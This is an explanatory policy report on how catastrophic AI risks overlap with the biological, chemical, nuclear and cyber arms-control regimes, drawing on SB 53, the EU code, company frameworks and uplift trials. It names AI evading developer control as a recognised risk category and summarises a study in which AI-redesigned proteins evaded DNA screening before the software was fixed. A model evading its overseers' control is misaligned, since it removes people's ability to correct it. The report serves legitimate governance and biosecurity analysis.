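# AI catastrophic risk and the existing biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber regimes

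## The claim that catastrophic AI risk is a separate field, and the four regimes it meets

Catastrophic AI risk is the danger that an artificial intelligence system will cause, or help someone cause, harm on a very large scale. The usual examples are an engineered epidemic, an attack that shuts down a country's power grid, and an AI system that its operators can no longer switch off. Researchers and company leaders have proposed international bodies to deal with these risks, often modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and found nuclear models especially prominent in proposals about global catastrophe and international security. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues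 (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, found earlier proposals for such an AI body to set standards, monitor compliance, detect unauthorised AI development or certify national regulators.

Critics reply, as Hatz also records, that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the whole economy. It is hard to see what one agency would do about a technology used to draft contracts, read X-rays and guide drones, or where its mandate (what its members have authorised it to do) would stop. Some proposals therefore confine the agency to catastrophic risks from frontier AI. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes frontier AI as the most advanced general-purpose systems, those that match or exceed today's best models across a wide variety of tasks. These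 proposals rest on the bounded-domain claim, which holds that catastrophic AI risks form a small, separable field that one specialised agency could govern.

### The claim at its strongest

Proponents of treating catastrophic AI risk as a separate field accept that AI affects everything. They argue that labour authorities can deal with a biased hiring tool, and medical regulators with a faulty diagnostic one, without a new world body. That leaves a short list of dangers that could kill people in large numbers, and these arise in the same few models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, counts twelve companies that had published safety policies for such models by December 2025. Inspecting a dozen companies would be easier than inspecting thousands of chemical plants.

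Developers also test for all these dangers with the same procedure, a capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do or help someone do. A developer can evaluate one model for biology, then for hacking, then for the rest. If one team with access to one model can check for all the dangers, it is fair to ask why several international bodies should each try.

The bounded-domain claim can also be defended on political grounds. The first AI summits, at Bletchley Park in 2023 and Seoul in 2024, dealt mainly with frontier safety. France, which hosted the Paris summit in February 2025, widened the agenda to access, work and sustainability. Bruun and colleagues report that this disappointed people who had wanted commitments on advanced AI, while long-standing critics of the focus on advanced AI welcomed it. Supporters of the claim can point to Paris as an example of a broad forum neglecting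 catastrophic risk. But 62 states, including China, signed the Paris declaration, though the United States and the United Kingdom did not. Many governments evidently want the broad agenda, and an agency that ruled it out might struggle to recruit them.

The claim that catastrophic AI risk is a small, separate field answers only the objection about breadth in Hatz's review. It doesn't address the other objections, which are that AI is digital and hard to detect, that private actors do much of the research, that governments disagree about the risks, and that the technology moves fast in unpredictable directions. Even against the objection about breadth, supporting the claim requires evidence of what the field includes, to establish that it is small, and of who already governs those things, to establish that it is separable.

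### How law and company policy draw the list

California enacted SB 53, a law on frontier AI developers, in September 2025. Its definition of catastrophic risk, in the text held by AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online collection of AI laws, has a measure of harm and a list of causes. The harm is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident to which a frontier model materially contributes. In that incident the model must do at least one of three things:

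- give expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon (the four go by the abbreviation CBRN);
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A frontier model, for this purpose, is a broadly trained, adaptable model whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 computing operations. The heavier duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The wording on cyberattacks seems not to cover a criminal who uses a model to break into a hospital network and directs each step, because a human is supervising.

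The European Union uses a different list. Its 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary document that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The safety chapter, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, names four "specified systemic risks" that every signatory must assess: CBRN attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence, including help to human attackers; and harmful manipulation, which means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of high-stakes decision-makers. Signatories must also look for further risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, with examples ranging from major accidents to discrimination, public mental health, non-human welfare and concentration of power. This requirement covers most of the risks that the bounded-domain claim was meant to exclude. Bruun and colleagues note that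 by January 2026 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed the code, Meta had refused, and no Chinese company had endorsed it.

Companies have their own lists of severe risks in their frontier safety frameworks, which are internal rules for finding such risks in their models and deciding what to do about them. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. One of these covers known weapons in the hands of people with basic technical training, and the other covers new weapons built by a well-resourced team. The remaining two thresholds concern misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and AI that automates research in fields such as weapons, energy and AI itself. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers CBRN, cyberattack, harmful manipulation, and a combined category of machine-learning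 research and misalignment.

OpenAI has two lists of risks. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* gives the company's own list, which covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and instantaneous or irremediable to be included. The second list is in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet the Californian and European rules, and it follows the four European headings.

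| Risk | SB 53 | EU code | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | No | Legal framework only | Yes |
| Cyberattack | Only without human oversight | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | No | Yes | No | Legal framework only | Yes |
| Loss of control or misalignment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Legal framework only | Yes |
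| Automated AI research | No | As a source of other risks | Yes | Yes, as self-improvement | Yes |

The lists are short and similar, which supports the first half of the claim. But chemical and biological weapons are the only entry that all five include without qualification, and there is even less agreement on what counts as a catastrophe. Anthropic uses the word for harms such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and expressly declines to adopt a statutory definition. Its threshold for new weapons concerns events comparable to COVID-19 or worse. California's threshold is 50 people. An agency using California's threshold would have far more cases than one using Anthropic's.

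The lists also change. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. According to its version history (Anthropic, 2026), a March 2025 revision added a threshold for CBRN weapons development by moderately resourced state programmes; the present thresholds name only chemical and biological weapons. The latest version of Google's policy adds "tracked capability levels", which cover significant risks below the company's threshold for severe ones. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definition of a frontier model. States negotiating an agency's mandate cannot redraft as quickly as companies can, so they would have to either fix a list that would soon be out of date or let the agency revise its own remit, which many of them would resist.

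### What the developers measure

Nearly all these lists rest on the idea of uplift, the added ability a person gains from an AI model compared with the tools they would otherwise use. Uplift is close to zero if the model repeats a procedure that is already in a textbook, but it may be large if the model identifies why a novice's experiment keeps failing and explains how to fix it.

The comparison needs a baseline, and California, OpenAI and Anthropic use different ones. California excludes information that anyone can find in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI foundation model. OpenAI measures the help a model gives novices against unlimited access to the tools of 2021. For new chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic compares with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed date prevents a model from looking harmless merely because it adds little to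 its predecessors. Under California's rule, dangerous information stops counting once it appears on an open website. The same model could pass one test and fail another, so an international agency would have to choose a baseline before it could compare two companies' results.

Google's framework for evaluating capabilities starts with staff identifying the main ways a model could lead to severe harm. They define the "critical capability level" as the smallest set of abilities a model would need to follow one of these paths. They then test the model with added software tools and extra computing power, so that the result reflects what a determined user could get out of it. When a model reaches an alert threshold, which is meant to give warning before the critical level, Google assesses how close the danger is and prepares a response. The European code adds that testers should match the skill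 of the people who might misuse the model, should have access to the version with the fewest safety restrictions, and should have at least 20 working days for most risks.

Even so, OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, and warns that some of its evaluations can help rule out a dangerous capability but cannot establish that a model has one. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capability, under its own framework, in its then unreleased Astra model. An agency would often have to act on findings that a capability could not be ruled out.

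The method is even harder to apply to harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release will often work better than testing before it. The argument that one procedure covers the whole list is strong for weapons and hacking but weak for persuasion.

### The regimes already in place

The European code specifies seven dangers if the four CBRN weapons are counted separately. Five are weapons or attacks that states already govern in some way. The other two are manipulation and loss of control, and loss of control has no treaty body. In international relations, a regime is the set of treaties, norms, organisations and meetings through which states govern one issue. The biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber regimes matter most here.

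The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) does the same for chemical weapons and also bans their use. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verifies compliance with the CWC. The IAEA applies accounting and inspection measures, called safeguards, to nuclear material. Cyberspace has no comparable treaty or inspectorate, only UN negotiations on how states should behave. Since 2026 these have had a permanent forum called the Global Mechanism.

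| Regime | Start | Membership | Staff (approximate) | Binding or voluntary | Who verifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BWC | Opened for signature 1972, in force 1975 | Nearly 190 states | A support unit of a few people | Binding | Nobody |
| CWC and OPCW | Opened for signature 1993, in force 1997 | 193 states | 500 | Binding | OPCW inspectors |
| IAEA | 1957 | 178 states (2024) | 2,500 | Binding for states with safeguards agreements | IAEA inspectors |
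| UN cyber process | Norms agreed 2015, Global Mechanism 2026 | Open to all 193 UN members | No organisation of its own; the UN Secretariat supports it | Voluntary norms, alongside existing international law | Nobody |

The last column shows the contrast that matters most for an AI agency. According to Wasil and colleagues, the OPCW can send a challenge inspection at 12 hours' notice, and the state concerned may not refuse it. The IAEA's board can refer a suspected violation to the UN Security Council. Under the BWC, states that suspect a breach consult one another. An AI agency with inspectors would therefore be a second inspectorate beside the OPCW but the only one in biology, though inspecting AI models is quite different from inspecting laboratories.

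Specialists in these regimes already treat AI as part of their own work and have not waited for a separate field to form. *Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* (Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues, 2025) collects briefs for EU governments on AI and chemical weapons, AI and biological weapons, AI in nuclear decision-making, and military AI in general.

### Four tests of overlap

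Whether a new agency would repeat the work of these regimes, depend on it or add to it turns on four questions.

Existing regimes and AI rules can govern different objects. Treaties can govern a weapon, a material or an act, while California and the EU regulate a model. Suppose a new model can guide a chemistry graduate through the production of a nerve agent. The CWC covers the nerve agent, but the model is neither a toxic chemical nor a munition, and it is not in the plants that OPCW inspectors visit. The same word can also refer to different objects. In the company frameworks, "nuclear" refers to help with building a weapon. In the EU briefs, the nuclear chapter is about AI inside nuclear command and control, the people, procedures and systems through which states oversee, order and launch their weapons.

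A second question is whom the rules bind. The weapons treaties bind states, which must then pass laws for the people and companies under them. SB 53 binds developers and excludes lawful activity of the US federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk. A government's use of a frontier model for weapons research could therefore fall under a treaty but outside the statute, while a company's careless release could fall under the statute without breaching any treaty. An agency made up of states but meant to regulate companies would have to work through national regulators or acquire a power over private firms that the older bodies mostly lack.

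Two bodies can deal with the same danger and do different jobs, so their functions also need comparing. International organisations set rules, review the science, verify compliance, investigate alleged breaches and assist their members. The OPCW and the IAEA do some of each, including technical help with peaceful chemistry and nuclear energy. Duplication is most likely in scientific review, where the UN General Assembly has already created an independent scientific panel on AI with 40 members. The panel's reports will inform policy without prescribing it.

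The last question is whether the existing regime, or the governments behind it, have information that an AI agency would need. To test for uplift, an evaluator must know at which steps most people who try to make a weapon fail. The European code therefore requires evaluation teams to have both technical skill and knowledge of the particular danger. For nuclear weapons, much of that knowledge is secret. OpenAI states that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, so its own nuclear assessment is incomplete. An international agency's assessment would be incomplete too, unless nuclear-armed states chose to help. The AI agency would also have to share information with the treaty bodies, since a company's test results may be the first sign of a danger that a treaty body exists to prevent.

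A new agency would duplicate an existing one if both covered the same object, the same actors and the same function. If the two overlap only in the information they use, the new agency depends on the older one for it and may have to negotiate access. If no existing regime governs the object or performs the function, the new agency adds something, whatever its subject is called.

Two forums can cover the same subject under different mandates, and states already use them that way. A group of government experts in Geneva has led talks on autonomous weapons since 2017, working by consensus and mainly on the law of armed conflict. Bruun and colleagues report that 96 states took part in UN consultations on the same weapons in New York in May 2025, where many welcomed the chance to discuss police use, human rights and the spread of such weapons to armed groups. Most wanted the New York talks to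 complement those in Geneva, although the meeting also revived an old argument over which forum was the right one.

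## Biological weapons: a ban that covers AI-designed agents but has no inspectors

The 15 articles of the Biological Weapons Convention already forbid states from doing most of what people fear AI will make possible in biological warfare. *Biological Weapons Convention*, the treaty page of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), lists 189 member states. The treaty provides no way to check whether they comply, and it does not directly bind the companies that build AI models.

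### What the treaty bans

In Article I, members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins, "whatever their origin or method of production", in types and quantities that peaceful purposes cannot justify. (Toxins also fall under the chemical treaty.) Peaceful purposes include protection against disease and attack, so vaccine research is lawful. The article uses a general purpose criterion, which bans agents according to their intended use rather than by listing them. A vaccine laboratory may keep a few vials of anthrax bacteria, but a government that grows the same bacteria by the tonne to fill bombs breaks the treaty. Richard Guthrie, who reports on the treaty's meetings for CBW Events, points out in *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that the criterion covers pathogens nobody has discovered yet.

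An AI-designed virus therefore needs no new prohibition. Members have confirmed this kind of reading at their review conferences, held about every five years. The second conference declared that Article I applies to all developments in microbiology, genetic engineering and biotechnology, in a declaration reproduced in the University of Bradford's *Lecture No 8* (2024). The sixth called the treaty comprehensive in scope and expressly included artificially created agents, and the BWC Seventh Review Conference (2011) based its own text on that wording.

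The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, also concludes in *The INTENT Framework* (2025) that the definition is future-proof and that states don't need to rewrite it. NTI says its weakness is that malicious intent is hard to prove. Two laboratories can hold the same virus, one for peaceful research and the other to develop a weapon.

AI makes that problem worse at the design stage. Article I bans developing a weapon but does not mention research, and a genome stored as a computer file is not yet a microbe. If military scientists have a model design a more contagious virus for use in war, other members could fairly argue that development has begun. But the scientists could describe the same work as threat assessment for a vaccine programme, and other members would then have to judge its purpose, probably without ever seeing the file.

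### Duties that stop at governments

Article III forbids members to transfer biological weapons to anyone or to help others make them. UNODA summarises the second duty as covering help to "anyone", but the treaty's wording for that duty mentions only states and international organisations. Later review conferences have interpreted the article as also covering recipients below state level. Article IV requires each member to take the necessary measures to prevent biological weapons work on its territory or under its control.

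Neither article binds a company directly. If a private developer releases a model that helps someone make a pathogen, whether it has broken the law depends on what its government enacted under Article IV. The 1990 American statute punishes anyone who knowingly develops biological agents as weapons or knowingly helps a foreign state or an organisation to do so. A company that trains a general-purpose model and tries to block misuse would rarely meet that description.

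UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, also works through national law. It requires every UN member to use domestic controls to keep biological, chemical and nuclear weapons from non-state actors. Smith, Brockmann and Bromley (2026) found in *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* that 185 of 193 states had filed the required first report, but only 38 had submitted an action plan.

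Article IV is open-ended, however. A government could decide, without any amendment to the treaty, that "necessary measures" include testing frontier models for biological capabilities. The BWC could thus reach AI companies indirectly, through national governments. But the treaty does not specify what such a test should involve, and members have no body to judge whether another member's measures are good enough.

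If a member suspects a breach, it can call for consultations under Article V or ask the Security Council to investigate under Article VI. Any permanent member of the Council can veto an investigation. In 2022, Russia asked the Council to investigate its allegations about laboratories in Ukraine, but the Council did not adopt the proposal. The UN Secretary-General can separately investigate alleged use of biological weapons. For routine transparency, states rely on voluntary annual reports about their laboratories, vaccine plants and defence programmes. Smith and colleagues count 60 members that reported every year from 2020 and 35 that had not reported once between 1987, when the practice began, and mid-2025. They attribute the gaps more to a shortage of staff than to political resistance.

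### How the treaty nearly got inspectors

Members once came close to adding inspections. From 1995, a negotiating body called the Ad Hoc Group worked on a protocol, a legally binding addition to the treaty. By July 2001 its chairman, Tibor Tóth, had replaced 343 pages of disputed wording with a 218-page compromise, according to USINFO (2001), a US government news service. On 25 July the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States would not support the text even with changes.

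Whitehair and Brugger, in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, record Mahley's reasons for the U.S. rejection. He said inspectors would have almost no chance of finding anything useful in a guilty country, which could hide its work at legitimate sites it did not have to declare. He also said the same visits could expose American companies' trade secrets and details of American biodefence, and he accused other governments of using the talks to undermine export controls. An official close to the negotiations told Whitehair and Brugger that no other country had withheld its support.

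In December the United States was the only country to ask members to end the group's mandate, the Arms Control Association reported. Defenders of the decision have argued that the talks were heading for deadlock anyway because some governments would not agree to any text until they got their way, but that prediction, which may have been right, was never tested.

More recent work supports Mahley's technical objection. The International Science Council (2025), in *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention*, judged that the traditional tools, pathogen lists and facility inspections, are increasingly inadequate given new biotechnology and AI. An inspector can count the fermenters in a facility but has nothing comparable to count when a design is stored on a laptop. Unlike Mahley, the council proposed a broader system of verification instead of giving up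 on it.

### Four years of talks and a deadline in December

The 2022 review conference reopened the subject by creating a Working Group with seven topics: international cooperation, scientific developments, transparency, compliance and verification, national implementation, help for states under biological attack, and the treaty's organisation and finances. It also planned two permanent mechanisms, one for scientific advice and one for cooperation and assistance, but states committed to them cautiously. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) repeats the 2022 decision to develop each one "with a view to establishing" it.

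The scientific mechanism matters most for AI. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes a hybrid of a body open to all members and a small reporting committee that does the concentrated technical work. Experts would serve as individuals and could form temporary groups on particular subjects. The cooperation mechanism would help poorer members with laboratories, training and equipment. Some delegations insist that the two mechanisms have equal weight, and negotiators have reordered paragraphs so that the texts match. A government that only wants scientific advice on AI therefore cannot get it without a deal on laboratory assistance.

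The group decides by consensus, so any member can block the whole report. According to Guthrie's daily reports in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), the great majority of delegations broadly backed the draft, while Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions. The United States also held up several passages. By the end of the August 2026 session, the treaty's secretariat calculated that delegations had agreed on 93.5 per cent of the text, formally or informally. But even formal agreement on a paragraph binds nobody until the group adopts the report as a whole.

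The remaining 6.5 per cent includes some of the treaty's oldest disputes. Importing countries want to be able to challenge refusals to sell them biological equipment and materials, and exporting countries want to keep the decision to themselves. Delegations disagree about whether the new bodies must also work by consensus, and about how much the annual meeting of members may decide between review conferences. The United States objected to letting donors other than member states pay into the assistance fund. Limiting the fund to member states would exclude the European Union, and the Netherlands warned that it was unlikely to contribute on its own if the EU could not.

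On verification, delegations agree that the 2027 review conference should set up another working group. They spent much of 2026 arguing over whether the group could consider legally binding measures and whether it should look at the whole treaty or, as the United States proposed, only at the duties not to make weapons and to destroy existing ones. In August they settled almost all the passages on what the group might discuss. Agreement in December would therefore lead to new talks about inspections, but inspections themselves would still be years away. The chair, Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer of Brazil, warned that some decisions may have to wait for the next conference, in 2032, unless the 2027 conference can put them into effect at once.

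The last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026 and was due to end on 11 December. Its outcome is pending. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned delegates by video that new technology was making biology's destructive power more accessible, and urged them to agree that week. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, had told delegates in August that failure would send them back to where they stood in 2021. Guthrie heard some delegates wonder privately whether another forum might work better, and suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons, as the obvious candidate.

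### An American offer of AI verification

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC with an AI verification system "that everyone can trust". This was a surprise because the US government had ended the protocol talks. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, advised members to spend less time analysing the proposal's details and to use the political opening.

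The initiative turned out to have few details. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, by a veteran observer of the treaty's meetings, follows it through the rest of the year. The passage took less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech, and the White House published no plan. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, reports that at the UN's disarmament committee that autumn, American diplomats encouraged other countries to join. But the United States submitted no working paper to the BWC talks in December.

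Instead, it held a lunchtime event on 15 December. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested that AI could help states fill in their annual reports, flag worrying research, detect outbreaks and improve checks on orders for synthetic DNA. DiNanno raised verification only in the last paragraph of the speech and did not connect it with AI.

Smith and colleagues explain why the idea has not moved past exploratory discussion. A program could search publications, satellite images and national reports for anomalies, but the data are incomplete, and peaceful and forbidden biology often look alike. The BWC also has no institution that could assess the program's output, hear a state's objections or act on the result. Without agreed standards for the data and the model, an accused government would blame the software, and Smith and colleagues warn that such a system could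 deepen disagreements.

More modest tools look more promising. UNIDIR describes a project at two Hamburg universities that uses AI to detect when someone has swapped the bacterial strain in an industrial process, while protecting the manufacturer's confidential data. Inspectors could use something like it, but only if a treaty gave them access to biological plants.

### How much AI helps

The case for bringing AI companies under new rules depends heavily on uplift, the extra ability a person gains from using a model. Researchers have measured uplift, or something close to it, using questions, written plans and laboratory work.

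Götting and colleagues (2025) built the *Virology Capabilities Test* from practical problems in virus research that experienced scientists solve and textbooks often omit. OpenAI and Anthropic ran trials in which people worked on questions or plans related to biological weapons, with or without a model. Two studies from early 2026 focused on novices. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by researchers at Scale AI, SecureBio and other companies and non-profits, tested novices on difficult problems at a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by the research group Active Site, tested novices in a laboratory.

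| Study | Participants | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, 2025 | AI models, and virologists answering in their own specialities | Virologists with internet access | OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, the virologists 22.1% on average |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biology PhDs and 50 students | Internet only | GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 for the PhDs and 0.25 for the students; neither gain was statistically significant |
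| Anthropic, 2025 | Small groups with up to two days to write a plan | Internet only | Plans scored 63% with Claude Opus 4 and 25% without |
| Scale AI, SecureBio and others, 2026 | Novices, on eight sets of computer-based tasks | Internet only | Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate |
| Active Site, 2026 | 153 novices, on five laboratory tasks | Internet only | 5.2% completed the core sequence with AI, 6.6% without |

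The studies done on paper or on screen show a clear rise between 2024 and 2026, although they used different tasks and their scores are not comparable. Partly because of its own result, Anthropic could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give dangerous help, so it released the model with stricter safeguards in May 2025. On the virology test, o3 beat 94 per cent of the specialists in their own fields. Because the test compares models with experts, it measures what a model knows, not whether a person can use that knowledge.

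Active Site's trial is the best evidence on that point, and it did not show the test scores carrying over. The researchers assigned participants at random, registered their plan in advance and kept the investigators from knowing who was in which group. AI made no significant difference to how many people completed the sequence, or to success on any single task.

AI quadrupled novices' accuracy on computer-based questions but made little difference to their laboratory work. A test question already describes the problem. In a laboratory, the novice has to notice that something has gone wrong, work out which details matter and describe them to the model, and then needs the manual skill to carry out its advice. Novices also don't get the most out of the models. In the computer-based study, models working alone often did better than the novices using them.

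Few people complete a long sequence of steps, which also makes an improvement hard to detect. Someone with a 40 per cent chance at each of five independent steps completes all five about 1 per cent of the time. Raising each chance to 56 per cent, a 1.4-fold improvement, increases the overall chance more than fivefold, but only to about 5.5 per cent, so a trial would need a great many participants to detect the difference. In Active Site's trial, the whole comparison rested on four people who finished with AI and five who finished without.

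The researchers' later statistical analysis estimates a 1.4-fold gain from AI on a typical task. The plausible range runs from 0.74, a slight hindrance, to 2.62, a large help. People with AI also tended to get further through the intermediate steps. So the trial rules out a dramatic effect of mid-2025 models on novices, but not a moderate one.

The trial is also dated, since its participants worked between June and August 2025 and the best models of December 2026 are far more capable. A trial with novices is also weak evidence about trained biologists. In December 2025 OpenAI and the start-up Red Queen Bio reported that GPT-5 had proposed changes that made a routine, harmless laboratory procedure 79 times as efficient, with scientists carrying out the work. By August 2026 the BWC chair was citing reports of AI-designed viruses unlike any found in nature. Those viruses attack only bacteria,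 but designing them took expertise that few novices have, and AI may help experts most.

### The DNA order as a checkpoint

A digital design cannot infect anyone until somebody turns it into physical DNA. Laboratories commonly order DNA from specialised manufacturers, many of which do synthesis screening: they compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This can catch a suspicious order whether the buyer got the idea from an AI model, a journal or a colleague.

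Screening of DNA orders developed largely outside both the BWC and AI law. The treaty does not mention it, though a state could require it under Article IV. California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for AI regulate model developers, not DNA manufacturers. Members of an industry consortium have screened orders voluntarily since 2009, but other companies can skip screening in countries that do not require it. The United States tied screening to federal research funding in 2024. An executive order of May 2025 told officials to revise or replace those rules within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. The European Commission proposed binding requirements in its draft Biotech Act in December 2025.

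AI can make nucleic acid screening less reliable because much of the software looks for similarity to known threats. Wittmann and colleagues (2025) tested this weakness in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in Science. They used AI to redesign 72 harmful proteins into tens of thousands of variants whose sequences differed but whose structures might still work, then submitted them to four screening programs. Some programs missed many of the variants. The researchers then worked with the suppliers on updates, after which the software caught about 97 per cent of the variants most likely to remain functional.

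The team made none of these proteins, so nobody knows how many would be harmful. The 3 per cent that escaped detection might include no dangerous proteins or some very dangerous ones. The team handled the problem much as software companies handle a security flaw, telling suppliers privately and publishing after a repair. It also restricted access to the sensitive data, which the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, now manages. IBBIS offers manufacturers a free, open-source screening system, which UNIDIR says covers more than fifty regulatory frameworks.

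The tools in the Science study were specialised programs for designing proteins. Such tools often come from university groups and need far less computing power than a frontier model, so an agency for frontier AI would have no authority over most of them. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report on biological threats (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), divides prevention into four areas: general-purpose models, biological data, biological AI tools, and DNA screening together with laboratory rules. Under the narrower proposals for an AI agency, only general-purpose models would clearly fall within its mandate.

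### Lewis's objection: the weapons are still hard to use

James Lewis, a technology policy specialist writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis in August 2026, doubts that any of this justifies a new agreement. Lewis argues that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, because they are unpredictable, difficult to deploy and liable to infect the attacker. In Lewis's view, AI may help someone design a more sophisticated weapon, but it doesn't reduce those obstacles. Lewis would supplement existing treaties such as the BWC, and considers calls for an international AI agreement premature.

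The uplift evidence supports Lewis's caution better than it supports the reasoning behind it. Most of Active Site's novices failed at the laboratory work, with or without AI. History also suggests that production is hard. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists in the 1990s, but its attempts at biological weapons failed before it turned to nerve gas. If production is an obstacle, a model that makes it easier removes some protection, even if using the weapon remains difficult.

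The five studies measured knowledge, plans or laboratory tasks, not whether anyone could use a weapon, so they can neither confirm nor refute the claim that AI does not reduce the operational difficulties. Fear of infecting its own side should restrain a government with an army and a population to protect much more than a group that wants mass death. A contagious disease also spreads partly on its own, which leaves less for an attacker to do.

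Lewis's argument about thresholds is stronger. An agreement on missiles can specify range and payload, but Lewis argues that nobody yet understands AI well enough to write a durable equivalent. The trials support this, because an honest evaluator could report a fourfold gain or no significant gain depending on the task. Amending existing treaties instead would be slow, however. A BWC amendment needs acceptance by a majority of members and binds only those that accept it, and the present Working Group has spent four years on recommendations alone.

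### Where an AI agency would fit

Scientific review is the function an AI agency would most clearly duplicate. In 2024 the InterAcademy Partnership (2024), a network of science academies, held a trial run of a BWC advisory body and chose AI as the subject. UNIDIR and the treaty's secretariat briefed members on frontier models in February 2026, in *Navigating frontier artificial intelligence* (2026). If the December report survives, the new mechanism will report to members every year, and an agency with its own biology panel would ask many of the same scientists the same questions. Cooperation between the two would need some care, because BWC delegates have already argued over whether to name the organisations their scientific body may work with, and some of them warned of duplication.

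An agency would depend much more on governments and companies for information than on the BWC, whose small support unit has no laboratories. National biodefence institutes know where weapons programmes tend to fail, and DNA manufacturers know who has placed suspicious orders. An agreement with the support unit would give the agency neither kind of information. The agency would have to persuade governments to share sensitive research and firms to share customer data, while not publishing details that would help attackers.

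An agency could add authority over the models. With access to companies' systems, it could choose one baseline for measuring uplift, repeat the laboratory trials with current models and experienced biologists, and require safeguards before release. No body under the BWC does this, and none of the Working Group's plans would give one the power to do so. Even with such an agency, the treaty would still have no inspectors.

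Its founders would also have to decide whether to include the specialised design tools. Without them, the agency would miss some of the AI most directly relevant to making a new pathogen, but including them would mean dealing with university laboratories across the world as well as a dozen large companies.

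## Chemical weapons: an inspectorate that watches plants and substances, not models

Unlike the biological treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) has an inspectorate, the OPCW. It verified the destruction of every stockpile that member states had declared, and the last of these, held by the United States, was destroyed in 2023. Much of its routine work now takes place in the ordinary chemical industry and depends on knowing which substances matter and which plants could make them. AI leaves the ban intact but could make those substances and plants harder to identify.

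### How verification works

The CWC's general purpose criterion works much like the BWC's and covers precursors (the ingredients for making a toxic chemical) as well as the chemicals themselves. For example, chlorine is lawful when a waterworks uses it to treat water, but it is a chemical weapon when someone drops a cylinder of it on a village.

The criterion was publicly tested in February 2026, when five European governments concluded that someone had poisoned Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader who died in prison in 2024, with epibatidine. This toxin, originally found in a frog, is not on any of the treaty's lists. The Director-General replied in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) that any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people is a chemical weapon, whether it comes from an animal or a laboratory. The same rule would apply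 to a nerve agent designed by an AI model.

Inspectors cannot check every chemical, so the treaty's negotiators drew up three lists, called schedules, and attached duties to each. They also added a category for large plants making unlisted organic chemicals.

| Category | Contents | Declaration threshold (per year) | Threshold for routine inspection (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Agents with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin and VX, and some close precursors | Almost any production; a state may hold at most 1 tonne in all | All declared facilities |
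| Schedule 2 | Chemicals that pose a significant risk but have some industrial use | 1 kg to 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Ten times the declaration threshold |
| Schedule 3 | Chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | Much of the remaining chemical industry | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes for some that contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

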